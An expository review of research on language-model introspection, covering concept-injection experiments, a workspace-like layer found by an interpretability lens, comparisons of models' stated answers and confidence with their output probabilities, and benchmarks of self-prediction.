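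This division holds more generally. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model's layers, the lens mostly shows concepts that persist across many tokens. Near the final layer, the words it shows suddenly start to match the next token much more often.

A language model can also make most of its predictions without the J-space. When researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say, its predictions of ordinary text changed little. At the strongest removal setting, however, the model got almost no two-step questions right. To answer "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", for example, the model has to think of a spider without naming it.

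The results most relevant to the reporting gap concern facts that a model uses both to predict text and to answer questions. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective, and the model predicted one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked what part of speech would come next. In another test, the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, which requires tracking the number of characters. Numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the length of a line. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 but did not affect where it broke the lines.

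A question can therefore bring information into the J-space that the model was already using elsewhere. This is encouraging for self-reports, because the model may be able to report normally hard-to-report information when asked. But the line-length test shows that a report can be wrong while the prediction it describes is unaffected.

Nobody has shown that a probability such as 0.5 for "mat" enters the J-space in this way. The lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it might miss "about half" even if the model represented it. However, when the model was about to name a sport or a country, the lens tended to rank the possible answers in the same order as the model's output did.

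### Parallels with the human workspace

Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache, whose work on the human workspace inspired much of the study, to comment on it. They call the discovery of the J-space a landmark and accept that its contents are available to many other processes in the model. Such availability is one of two functions they consider necessary for a machine to be conscious. The other is self-monitoring, the ability to gather information about one's own processing. They see only "preliminary signatures" of it in the model. Reporting one's own probabilities seems to require self-monitoring.

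They also doubted that information enters the J-space in an all-or-nothing way, as it seems to enter human awareness. After the first draft of the commentary, Gurnee and colleagues added an analysis that gives some evidence that it does. They fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. Activations in the early layers reflected the proportions, but from about the layer where the J-space begins to carry meaningful content, they jumped to one country or the other.

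If the same happened to predictions, accurate reports would be much harder. A state that represented probabilities of 0.5 for "mat" and 0.3 for "floor" might reach the J-space as "mat" alone, without the proportions. This is speculative, because the experiment blended words the model was reading, not words it expected.

Another doubt was about capacity, since 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items people can hold in mind. Many of the 25 turned out to be aspects of one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the J-space held about six at a time across all layers, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache say it is still unclear whether these limits resemble human ones.

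Some of the other differences they list are physical. The brain probably has specialised cells for its workspace, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents. Dehaene and Naccache think this difference matters little for whether machines can be conscious. They think it matters more that signals in the brain travel in loops, which can sustain a thought, while a transformer passes information up its layers once per token.

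### Planting a concept

A model's report about itself is hard to check when nobody knows the right answer. In experiments published in 2025 and again in 2026, Lindsey avoided this problem by creating the internal state that the model has to report. To insert the concept "bread", an experimenter records the model's activations on a prompt about bread and subtracts its average activations on prompts about other words. The experimenter then adds the difference to the residual stream while the model reads an unrelated prompt.

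Researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and do so in some trials. They then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. The prompt is the same whether or not they inject a concept, so the model can't find the answer in the text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected concepts in some trials and named them correctly. Injecting a concept didn't make them more likely to answer "yes" to factual questions whose answer is clearly "no".

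Gurnee and colleagues connected this test to the J-space. When they planted the lens direction for "lightning" in a user's message, the model reported lightning when asked about injected thoughts, but didn't mention it elsewhere in its response. After they disabled the 1% of attention heads that did most to copy J-space contents between positions, the model reported planted concepts 9% of the time, down from 54%. Disabling randomly chosen heads didn't reduce the rate.

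Smaller models fail the check that uses factual questions. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) planted concepts in Llama 3.1 8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. They asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, and also asked it factual questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Planting a concept raised the score for "yes" by almost exactly the same amount on both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.999, so the model's apparent detections were just a general tendency to say yes.

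A harder task avoids this bias toward agreement by asking the model which sentence contains the planted concept. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of up to 88% with ten sentences, where guessing would give 10%. But Rubin and colleagues caution that the trace of a planted vector is easy to find, so a model that can locate it may still be unable to report much else about its processing.

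### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the most favourable layer, Qwen3 235B detected a planted concept in 54% of its coherent responses, and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither model reported a concept when none had been planted, but with only 30 such trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama, the true rate of false alarms could still be a few percent.

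Both models were much worse at naming the concept, with at most 14% of responses correct at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The models' wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had planted. If the models had partial access to the content, one would expect wrong answers to resemble the right ones, such as "flour" for "bread".

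Even the correct names may not come from introspection. Planting "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread, so it may say the word without having recognised anything. Three results fit this explanation. When Lederman and Mahowald planted the concept only while the model read the prompt, and not while it answered, detection stayed about the same but the model named the concept less often, especially when they planted it in later layers. Correct names also came later in the response than wrong ones. Changing the model's earlier reply from "Ok." to "Bread." improved naming far more than detection.

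Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, who may notice their own reaction and then invent a plausible reason for it. On this account, the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is. Such a report carries little information, like a report from a reader who could say that a word was unexpected but not which words they had expected.

Detection isn't entirely reliable. At one of the better settings, Qwen also claimed in 29% of responses that it felt as if it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. A tendency to agree with strange suggestions probably explains part of the effect, but not all of it, because Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims.

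A model's internal states can also show evidence of detection when its answer does not. In trials where the models said they had noticed nothing, the researchers estimated the ratio of "yes" to "no" at each layer. In the middle layers, this ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without a planted concept, and later layers pushed it back down. Macar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Adding one learned vector to its activations increased its reports of detection by about 75% on concepts not used to learn the vector, while leaving the underlying processing largely unchanged. Whether a model reports detection therefore depends on its threshold for saying "yes" as well as on the internal signal, and training after the base stage seems to affect that threshold.

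### Strange activations or strange text

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspect that models are noticing irregularities in general. To test this, they added trials in which the oddity was in the text. They told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, instead of planting the concept in the activations.

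When Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injected thought" or "no interference", they detected many planted concepts and rarely raised false alarms. But they also described the odd instructions as injected thoughts. The researchers then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. With that option, Llama's accuracy was close to chance, and it chose "injected thought" far too often. Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. A third model, Qwen2.5 72B, hardly reported any interference.

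This is a strong objection to the claim that these models can distinguish what happens in their activations from what happens in their input. It is a weaker objection to self-reporting in general, since a model can respond to a real internal change but misidentify its source. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models in Lindsey's study because only Anthropic can alter their activations.

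They also argue that success on a better test wouldn't be enough to show introspection, because everything a language model does depends on its activations. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its own representation of the review, but nobody calls that introspection. In their view, introspection requires a second process that is about the first, and showing that it exists requires evidence about the model's internal mechanism.

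This requirement seems stricter than necessary for the reporting gap. A model's stated probability of "mat" would be useful if it reliably rose and fell with the model's implicit probability, even if no separate monitoring process had produced it.

### How a change becomes an answer

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed three small models ten labelled tokens and either inserted a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own earlier words as a clue. With concepts selected because they worked well, the models found the right position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions.

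Two groups of attention heads affect what the model reports. The first group, which the researchers call gate heads, affects whether the model reports a change at all. The researchers selected 32 of these heads in the middle layers of each model. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run with no planted concept, the model tended to answer "none" even though the concept was still there. The second group, one or two router heads in a later layer, influences which position the model names.

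To separate the two roles, the researchers started with a run that had no planted concept. They replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with a concept planted at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with a concept planted at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run about 38% to 40% of the time and the position from the gate heads' run 3% to 5% of the time.

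Concepts that the models located well produced only slightly larger internal changes than concepts they rarely located. The two groups differed more in how closely these changes matched what the gate heads respond to. A large change can therefore go unreported if these heads aren't sensitive to it.

Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that noticing an anomaly can count as introspection if the anomaly is internal and causes the report. They also tested two simpler explanations. The models rarely chose a position when the researchers wrote the concept's name there without adding a vector to the activations. Adding a random vector of the same size didn't make the models choose the position either, so they weren't responding only to the size of the change. These results make it less likely that the models would choose a position with any kind of anomaly, but the researchers didn't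 have them choose between altered activations and strange text.

These heads are also limited by their depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the router head is in layer 17, so it can't read a state that forms in the more than a dozen layers after it. Nobody has tested whether reports about predictions rely on the same head, but if they do, they would miss the last part of the computation behind a prediction.

### Training models to locate planted concepts

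Models can improve at these tests with training. Hahami and colleagues planted concepts in one of ten sentences and trained three Llama models to give the number of the altered sentence. The training loss was the negative log of the probability the model gave to the correct number. The table shows accuracy averaged over many layers and strengths, after training with concepts planted at randomly chosen layers.

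| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

With training, the smallest model went from guessing to being right more than half the time, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell only slightly, from 49.1% to 46.7%. The larger models could already locate concepts perfectly at their best settings, so the training mainly increased the range of settings at which they succeeded.

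The details of the training mattered a lot. The 1B model reached only 28.2% when the researchers always planted the concept in the same layer, and 14.9% when they planted random vectors instead of concepts. This suggests that it learned to recognise certain kinds of disturbance rather than to inspect its activations in general.

Hahami and colleagues argue that the skill generalises. Their evidence is that the 1B model also improved at a task it had not been trained on, identifying which of two sentences contained the more strongly planted concept. Its average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would give 50%, and the version that reached 60.6% on the original task scored only 47.8% on this one. Training raised the best accuracy at any single setting from 49.9% to 100%, so the model could compare strengths under some conditions, but given its average, it must have done worse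 than guessing under others.

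## Comparing what models say with the probabilities they compute

To test whether a model can report the probabilities it computes in ordinary use, researchers can read them from its output layer, ask the model about the same text, and compare its answers with the probabilities. Planting a concept in a model doesn't test this, because it shows only whether the model can detect something researchers put there.

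### Two ways to test a model's grammar

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) introduced this comparison. A researcher can test a model's grammar directly by giving it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and reading the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The researcher can also test it by asking. In that case, the prompt presents the same words as the start of a sentence and adds the question "What word is most likely to come next?", and the researcher compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as answers.

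Hu and Levy tested six models, the largest of them versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on four tasks. The models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose whether an archer released an "arrow" or an "interview", judged whether "Every child have studied" is good English, and compared that sentence with the correct version. Measuring the models' probabilities directly nearly always gave better results than asking the models questions. Their answers matched their probabilities less closely as the task became less like predicting a word and as the wording of the question moved further from the plain sentence.

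Linguists distinguish what speakers know about their language (competence) from how they use it on a given occasion (performance). Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities are like competence and its answers like performance. A model that answers a grammar question wrongly may still assign the right probabilities, so wrong answers alone don't show that it lacks grammatical knowledge.

One of their tasks seems unfair to the asking method. They expected a perfect answerer to produce the same distribution under both methods, but they asked for the most likely word. The cat predictor should therefore answer "mat" every time, not half the time. If the score is the log probability of the actual next word, this correct answer scores very badly whenever that word is "floor". The tasks with two options avoid the problem, because under both methods the model only has to favour the right option.

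Measuring a model's probabilities directly isn't always more accurate than asking it. In a small test in Mandarin, Hu and Levy found that GPT-3.5 picked the better sentence about 80% of the time when asked, but gave it the higher probability only 60% of the time. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested how models interpret what speakers imply, found that neither method was consistently better, though the two often disagreed.

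### Why a matching answer isn't enough

If a model answers "are" and also gives "are" the higher probability, it may just be answering from general knowledge of English. Evidence of privileged access has to come from cases where a model's probabilities differ from those of other systems and its answers match its own probabilities.

A model's answers can match its own probabilities better than they match another model's even if it has no privileged access to its own. Comparing the two matches can therefore be a misleading test of privileged access if the two models are very different. Suppose model A answers purely from general knowledge of English, and its answers correlate with that knowledge at 0.4. A's probabilities correlate with the same knowledge at 0.9, and those of a weaker model, B, at 0.5. If nothing else connects the answers to the probabilities, A's answers correlate with its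 own probabilities at 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36, and with B's at 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20.

A third model, C, can reveal the mistake if it closely resembles A. If C's probabilities also correlate with general knowledge at 0.9, A's answers will match C's probabilities exactly as well as they match A's own.

### Using a near twin as the outside observer

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) used this control in a study of 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some of the OLMo models were nearly identical, trained on the same data in a different random order.

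For grammar, the researchers used 1,048 pairs of sentences that differed in a small detail that made one of them ungrammatical. A model's direct preference for sentence S₁ over S₂ is

Direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

They also asked each model about the sentences in eight ways, including "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?" The model had to answer "1" or "2". Because models can favour one of the numbers regardless of the sentences, the researchers asked each question that compared two sentences in both orders and averaged the results:

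Asked = ½ [log P("1") − log P("2")], with S₁ listed first,
 + ½ [log P("2") − log P("1")], with S₁ listed second.

If a model prefers S₁ by 0.5 but also leans towards "1" by 1, the two brackets are 1.5 and −0.5. Their average is 0.5, so the bias cancels.

For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the correlation between A's Asked scores and B's Direct scores, including the case where A and B are the same model. They then tested whether a model's match with itself was higher than its similarity to itself would predict:

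r(Asked of A, Direct of B) = a + b × r(Direct of A, Direct of B) + c.

The correlation on the right measures how similar the two models' probabilities are. The term c depends on whether A and B are the same model, near twins, a base model and its chat version, members of one family, or unrelated. Privileged access would make c higher when A and B are the same model.

The word-prediction test worked the same way, with a choice between two endings. One item from the news set began "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their" and offered "base" or "untrained". Nearly every model gets items like this right, which makes models hard to tell apart. The researchers added nonsense sentences and random strings of words because these have no right answer, which leaves more room for models to differ in which ending they prefer. The four sets (news, Wikipedia, nonsense sentences and random strings)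 had 1,000 items each.

### Small correlations and no advantage for the model itself

The models were accurate by both methods, so they evidently understood the questions. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better on grammar when the researchers used their probabilities, and larger ones did better when asked. This might explain why Hu and Levy, who used older models, mostly found that using probabilities worked better.

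Even so, the two methods agreed only weakly. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect. On grammar, kappa was about 0.25. If each method picked the grammatical sentence 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean they agreed on only 86.5%.

The main grammar analysis excluded pairs on which nearly all models agreed, leaving 294. On these, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. At 0.25, a model's answers account for about 6% of the variation in its probabilities.

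The OLMo models provide the cleanest comparison. The table shows the average correlation of a model's answers first with the probabilities of other OLMo models, including nearly identical models and models of a different size, and then with its own probabilities.

| Test | Other OLMo models | The model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, pairs with some disagreement | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 |
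| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| News | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. When Song, Mahowald and Hu analysed all 21 models, a model's answers in the main grammar test matched its own probabilities about 0.03 better than those of unrelated models. After they controlled for similarity, the advantage reversed, and models matched their own probabilities about 0.05 less well than expected.

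The reversal doesn't mean that models know themselves worse than they know others. It also occurs in the example of models A, B and C, where the similarity between A and B is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and between A and C it is 0.81. In both cases, the match with A's answers is 0.44 times the similarity. A's similarity to itself is 1, so this line predicts a match of 0.44, but the actual match is 0.36. Answers based on shared knowledge will therefore fall below the line, and those of a model with a little privileged access could too.

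Comparing near twins avoids that problem but makes a small amount of privileged access hard to detect. The similarity between the twins' probabilities wasn't significantly lower than a model's similarity to itself. Suppose two twins' probabilities correlated at 0.95, and a model's answers really did follow its own probabilities, with a correlation of 0.40. The answers would then correlate with the twin's probabilities at 0.38, and a gap of 0.02 would be easy to miss. The study is therefore good evidence against strong privileged access in these models, but weak evidence against a slight amount. Song, Mahowald and Hu acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

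### How agreement can hide what a model knows

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) show that similarity between models can hide information that only one of them has. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. On ordinary test sets, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a classifier could predict one model's success from another's.

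The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Classifiers that used a model's own activations now did about 5% better on factual questions, but still had no advantage on mathematics. The classifiers relied on activations, not on anything the models reported, so the result shows only that a model can contain information about itself that an outsider lacks.

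The same approach would sharpen the test of near twins. Researchers could select the sentence pairs on which two twins have opposite preferences and check whether each twin's answers match its own probabilities or the other twin's. Song, Mahowald and Hu used a much looser filter, keeping any pair on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

The outside observer can also be a simple classifier. Singh and colleagues re-examined a test in which a model sees example sentences with labels calculated from its activations, and then has to label new sentences. Models can do this, but a simple classifier that saw only the words, before any of the model's layers had processed them, did at least as well. Success on the test therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model knows its own activations. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than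 always choosing the most common label.

### Whether a model knows its own temperature

Comşa and Shanahan chose temperature to illustrate their lightweight definition of introspection because people have nothing like it, so a model can't copy a human self-report. They had rejected an example in which Google's Gemini, asked how it had written a poem, claimed to have read it aloud several times, because the model could have copied that claim from human self-reports. Temperature is causally connected to the model's report because the setting affects the text, which the model then reads to infer the setting. If the inference is accurate, their definition counts it as introspection.

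Song, Lederman and colleagues tested four GPT and Gemini models at temperature settings from 0 to 2. Besides the experiment with crazy and factual sentences, they tested whether a model can judge its own temperature better than outsiders can, as their stricter definition requires. They used sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5 and had three judges say whether the temperature was low or high: the model that had just written the sentence, the same model shown the sentence as someone else's text, and a different model. Accuracy was no better than chance, and the writer had no advantage over the other judges.

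These reports would mostly fail the lightweight definition too, since it requires accuracy. But Comşa and Shanahan discussed a few examples from older Gemini models and did not claim a success rate.

Lindsey finds the stricter definition more compelling. Zakharova argues against the lightweight one in *Missing the Subject*. If you feel pain, you can't be mistaken about whose pain it is, but a model that infers its temperature from a strange sentence can be mistaken about whose temperature it is, because another model might have written the sentence. Zakharova also argues that current models lack the lasting self that introspection requires, but this matters less to the accuracy of their reports.

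Temperature is an odd test of access to internal states because it is applied only after the model has computed its scores. No layer contains the setting, so a model has to infer it. A model might still have an advantage over outsiders if it could tell how surprising its own words were. Measured by the original probabilities, words drawn from the cat distribution have an average surprisal of 1.65 bits at a temperature of 1 and about 1.98 bits at a temperature of 2. The models didn't seem to use this clue, or perhaps one sentence was too short for it to help. Either way, a model's failure to report its temperature is weak evidence about whether it can report the probabilities it computes.

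### Predicting one's own answer

*Me, Myself, and π*, a March 2026 paper by Naphade and colleagues, reaches a more positive conclusion. In its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, models must predict their own behaviour without writing out any reasoning, so they can't produce the answer first and then read it. The paper counts a model as introspective about a property of its behaviour, such as the second word of its answer, if the model can work out that property directly and accurately.

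In one task, the model sees a request for a piece of creative writing and has to predict the k-th word of its answer. Models predicting themselves averaged about 55%, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often a common word such as "The" would have been right. The range of k also matters, because predicting the first word is almost the same as starting the answer. The paper gives the range as 1 to 10 in one place and 1 to 3 in another. If it was 1 to 3 and models always got the first word right, they would need only about 32% on the other two to average 55%.

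Another task asks a model to forecast a choice it will make after reasoning. The researchers generated 750 ethical dilemmas, each with two options, and kept the 196 on which three AI judges disagreed most. The model reasoned through each dilemma ten times, each time stating a probability for each option, and the researchers averaged the results. They then asked the model for two quick answers, its immediate view of the dilemma and a forecast of what it would conclude after reasoning.

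Suppose the reasoned probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the immediate ones are 0.5 and 0.5, and the forecast is 0.7 and 0.3. The immediate probabilities then diverge from the reasoned ones by 0.28 bits, and the forecast diverges by 0.04 bits. GPT-5.2's forecasts were on average much closer to its reasoned probabilities than its immediate probabilities were.

Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have access to their own long-term behaviour. But asking for a forecast might just make a model consider the dilemma more carefully. Their analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, is consistent with this explanation. When the model made a forecast, one late layer spread its attention more evenly over the text, and copying that pattern into the run where it gave its immediate view produced 23.9% of the shift between the two answers. They suggest that the wider attention leads to a broader analysis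 of the dilemma, which would not require the model to know anything about itself.

### Whether the outsiders had a fair chance

The main evidence for privileged access in *Me, Myself, and π* is that, over all the tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did on average (p = 0.021). Chance is an unlikely explanation for this result, but similarity remains a possible one.

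The comparison has no control like the one in Song, Mahowald and Hu. The outsiders were models from several companies, and the researchers averaged their scores instead of singling out the one most like the model in question. They also chose tasks on which the models' answers differed widely, which keeps a model from succeeding just by giving the answer every model would give. But this also puts the outsiders at a disadvantage, because an outsider that gives its own answer will often be wrong about a very different model, just as B was a poor match for A.

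The size of the advantage is also unclear. The results include scores for ten named models and a separate row labelled "Self Introspection".

| Task | Average of the ten models | "Self Introspection" |
|---|---|---|
| k-th word | 52.3% | 54.6% |
| Choice after reasoning | 62.5% | 68.7% |
| Recognising which prompt led to a text | 43.4% | 39.1% |
| Guessing a word from clues | 95.3% | 94.4% |

The paper doesn't explain how the two columns relate. The named models' scores appear to cover predictions about all the models, while the separate row covers only each model's predictions about itself. If so, the models did about 2 points better at predicting themselves with the k-th word and 6 points better with the dilemmas, but slightly worse on the other two tasks.

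A small training experiment comes closer to solving the problem of similarity. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to use one of 50 arbitrary labels as the first or second word of its response to each of 500 prompts. The model's predictions then improved on questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which had not appeared in training. Because the labels were random, no outsider could have worked them out from general knowledge.

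However, Qwen may only have learned to associate each prompt with a label. It would then tend to give that label whenever the prompt appeared, whatever the question was, especially because the researchers allowed only the 50 labels as answers. They could have checked this by asking Qwen what a different model's first word would be. If Qwen gave the same label, its answer about itself would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

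### Where the results conflict

The two studies that compare models with outsiders have compatible data, although their conclusions seem to contradict each other. Song, Mahowald and Hu also found that models matched themselves slightly better than they matched unrelated models, but this advantage disappeared after accounting for similarity between models. Introspect-Bench does not make that adjustment. The studies therefore disagree about whether beating a dissimilar outsider is evidence of privileged access, and the stricter control used by Song, Mahowald and Hu seems right.

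The studies also measure different things. Song, Mahowald and Hu compared models' answers with probabilities from the output layer, which directly tests the reporting gap. Introspect-Bench compared models' predictions with the words they later wrote or the probabilities they later stated. A model could do well on that comparison by correctly predicting that it will say "80%", even if the probability it computes is 50%.

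Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how introspection is defined. Predicting the third word of one's own answer counts as introspection by the standard of Introspect-Bench, but probably not by that of Song, Lederman and colleagues, who ask whether an outsider could do better with the same amount of computation. An outsider with access to the model could have it write the first three words, which takes no more computation than having it write out a prediction, and would almost always be right. Forecasting a reasoned choice is a stronger candidate for introspection, because running the reasoning ten times takes far more computation than a forecast. But another model's forecast takes just as little, so whether the model's own forecast counts as introspection again depends on how well a similar model would do.

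Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, but only after being trained to do so. The missing experiment would have nearly identical models without such training, such as the OLMo models, predict the k-th word of their own answers and of each other's. Small differences in probability can make two such models' answers diverge after a few words, so the test would have a real chance of detecting any privileged access.

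## Stated confidence and stated distributions

Chatbot users are more likely to ask how confident a model is in its answer than what probability it assigned to a particular word. Models readily give a number, even without the training that can make such numbers more accurate. But the number may have little to do with the probabilities that produced the answer.

### One question, three measures

Suppose someone asks a model to answer with only the name of Australia's capital. The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Canberra", 0.3 to "Sydney" and 0.1 to "Melbourne". Researchers can measure its confidence in "Canberra" in three ways.

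Researchers can read each token's probability from the model's output layer. Many studies take the geometric mean over an answer's tokens, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. If "Canberra" consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and nearly 1, the geometric mean is √0.6, or about 0.77.

Researchers can also ask the model the same question repeatedly, as Eikema and colleagues did. If it answers "Canberra" 12 times out of 20, its estimated confidence is again 0.6, with a typical error of 11 percentage points. This method works without access to the output layer.

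When asked how sure it is, a language model might answer "90%". *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes also using the probabilities of the other numbers the model might have stated. If the model gives "90" a probability of 0.7 and "60" a probability of 0.3, it will state one or the other, but their weighted average is 81%. These averages make finer distinctions than the stated numbers do. In one test, reaching at least 98% accuracy required discarding 28.1% of the answers using the averages and 39.7% using the stated numbers.

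The three measures can differ even if a model reports perfectly. Asked for a prime number below 10, a model might give 2, 3, 5 and 7 a token probability of 0.25 each. If it is asked repeatedly, about a quarter of its answers will be 7, but it should state 100% confidence that 7 is correct. The first two measures show how likely the model is to give an answer, while stated confidence usually refers to how likely that answer is to be true.

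In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues partly avoided this problem with an early method called P(True). The model answers a question and is then asked whether its answer is true, and the researchers read the probability of "True" from the output layer. For the answer "7", this probability could be close to 1. They also defined P(IK), for "I know", which estimates whether the model can answer a question at all. They usually computed P(IK) with a classifier added to the model, so it measures what information the model contains rather than what the model can report.

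### How far stated confidence departs from token probabilities

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews this research alongside work on people. It distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give a sensitivity of 0.5, as would giving every answer the same confidence, even if that confidence were well calibrated. According to the review, studies consistently find that token probabilities are more sensitive than stated confidence. Steyvers and Peters interpret this as a difference between what models represent internally and what they express.

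Recent measurements on small models show large gaps between stated confidence and token-probability confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher on the same questions. One of the models, Gemma 3 4B, was right 15.7% of the time. Its calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, was 0.497 for token probabilities and 0.783 for stated confidence. If it was overconfident throughout, its token probabilities averaged about 65% and its stated confidence about 94%. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the highest possible confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, so their answers hardly vary with their uncertainty.

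The gap can also depend on language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on questions in English and in African languages. In the African languages, the calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, while in English the two errors were about equal. Stated confidence was worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones in both settings, so the two measures differed in sensitivity in English even though their calibration was similar.

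The token probability of an answer depends heavily on the text before the answer, but these comparisons treat it as a fixed property of the model. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to four sets of questions and measured their probability in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the context changed whether token probabilities or stated confidence was better calibrated.

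Part of the reason may be that chat models tend to answer in full sentences. After a bare question, a model may be likely to begin with "The capital of Australia is", which makes "Canberra" an improbable first word however confident the model is. Consistent with this, most of the change appeared when Kim and Kang changed the instruction, and asking only for a short guess produced much of the effect.

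The fairest way to measure the reporting gap is probably to compare stated confidence with token probabilities in the context where the model produced the answer. In that context, token probabilities had an average sensitivity of 0.757 and a calibration error of 0.308, compared with 0.702 and 0.433 for stated confidence. After a bare question, the sensitivity of token probabilities was only 0.568, which could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the models' reports contained more information than their probabilities.

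Stated confidence seems to reflect more than the token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined activations at the line break after a model's answer. These activations explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities could explain. This result alone doesn't show whether the model is evaluating its answer there, much as it does for P(True), or has learned to sound sure about some topics.

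### What models take "unlikely" to mean

Models often express confidence in words, which can introduce another error into their reports. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions of likelihood, then compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people. Their numbers were close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", and somewhat higher for the rest. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. Some people place this word near zero and others near 50.

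There is only weak evidence that the upward bias for negative words such as "unlikely", which the paper's abstract emphasises, is larger than the bias for positive words. The difference averaged about 2.1 points. It was at best borderline statistically significant, and it was not significant when models also had to explain their numbers.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model uses these words consistently. They gave the model a number, asked for a matching word or phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase meant. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and below 8 for most of the larger models. Four small models did worse than the 25-point average error that always answering 50 would produce.

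A model can pass this test without access to its own confidence. It might reliably translate 20% into "unlikely" and back, but still call an answer "unlikely" after giving it a probability of 0.8. The results suggest that large models' errors come much less from misunderstanding the words than from choosing the wrong level of confidence to express.

### Acting on confidence without stating it

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests whether models can use their confidence without reporting it, an approach borrowed from research on animals. In the Delegate Game, a model is first given 50 questions and told which ones its teammate got right. It is then given a different, hard question, which it either answers or passes to the teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many right answers as possible.

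Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest, and its teammate is right 60% of the time. Either alone would score 60%. If the model answers the first half and delegates the second, the team scores 75%. A model that couldn't tell the two halves apart would gain nothing from delegating.

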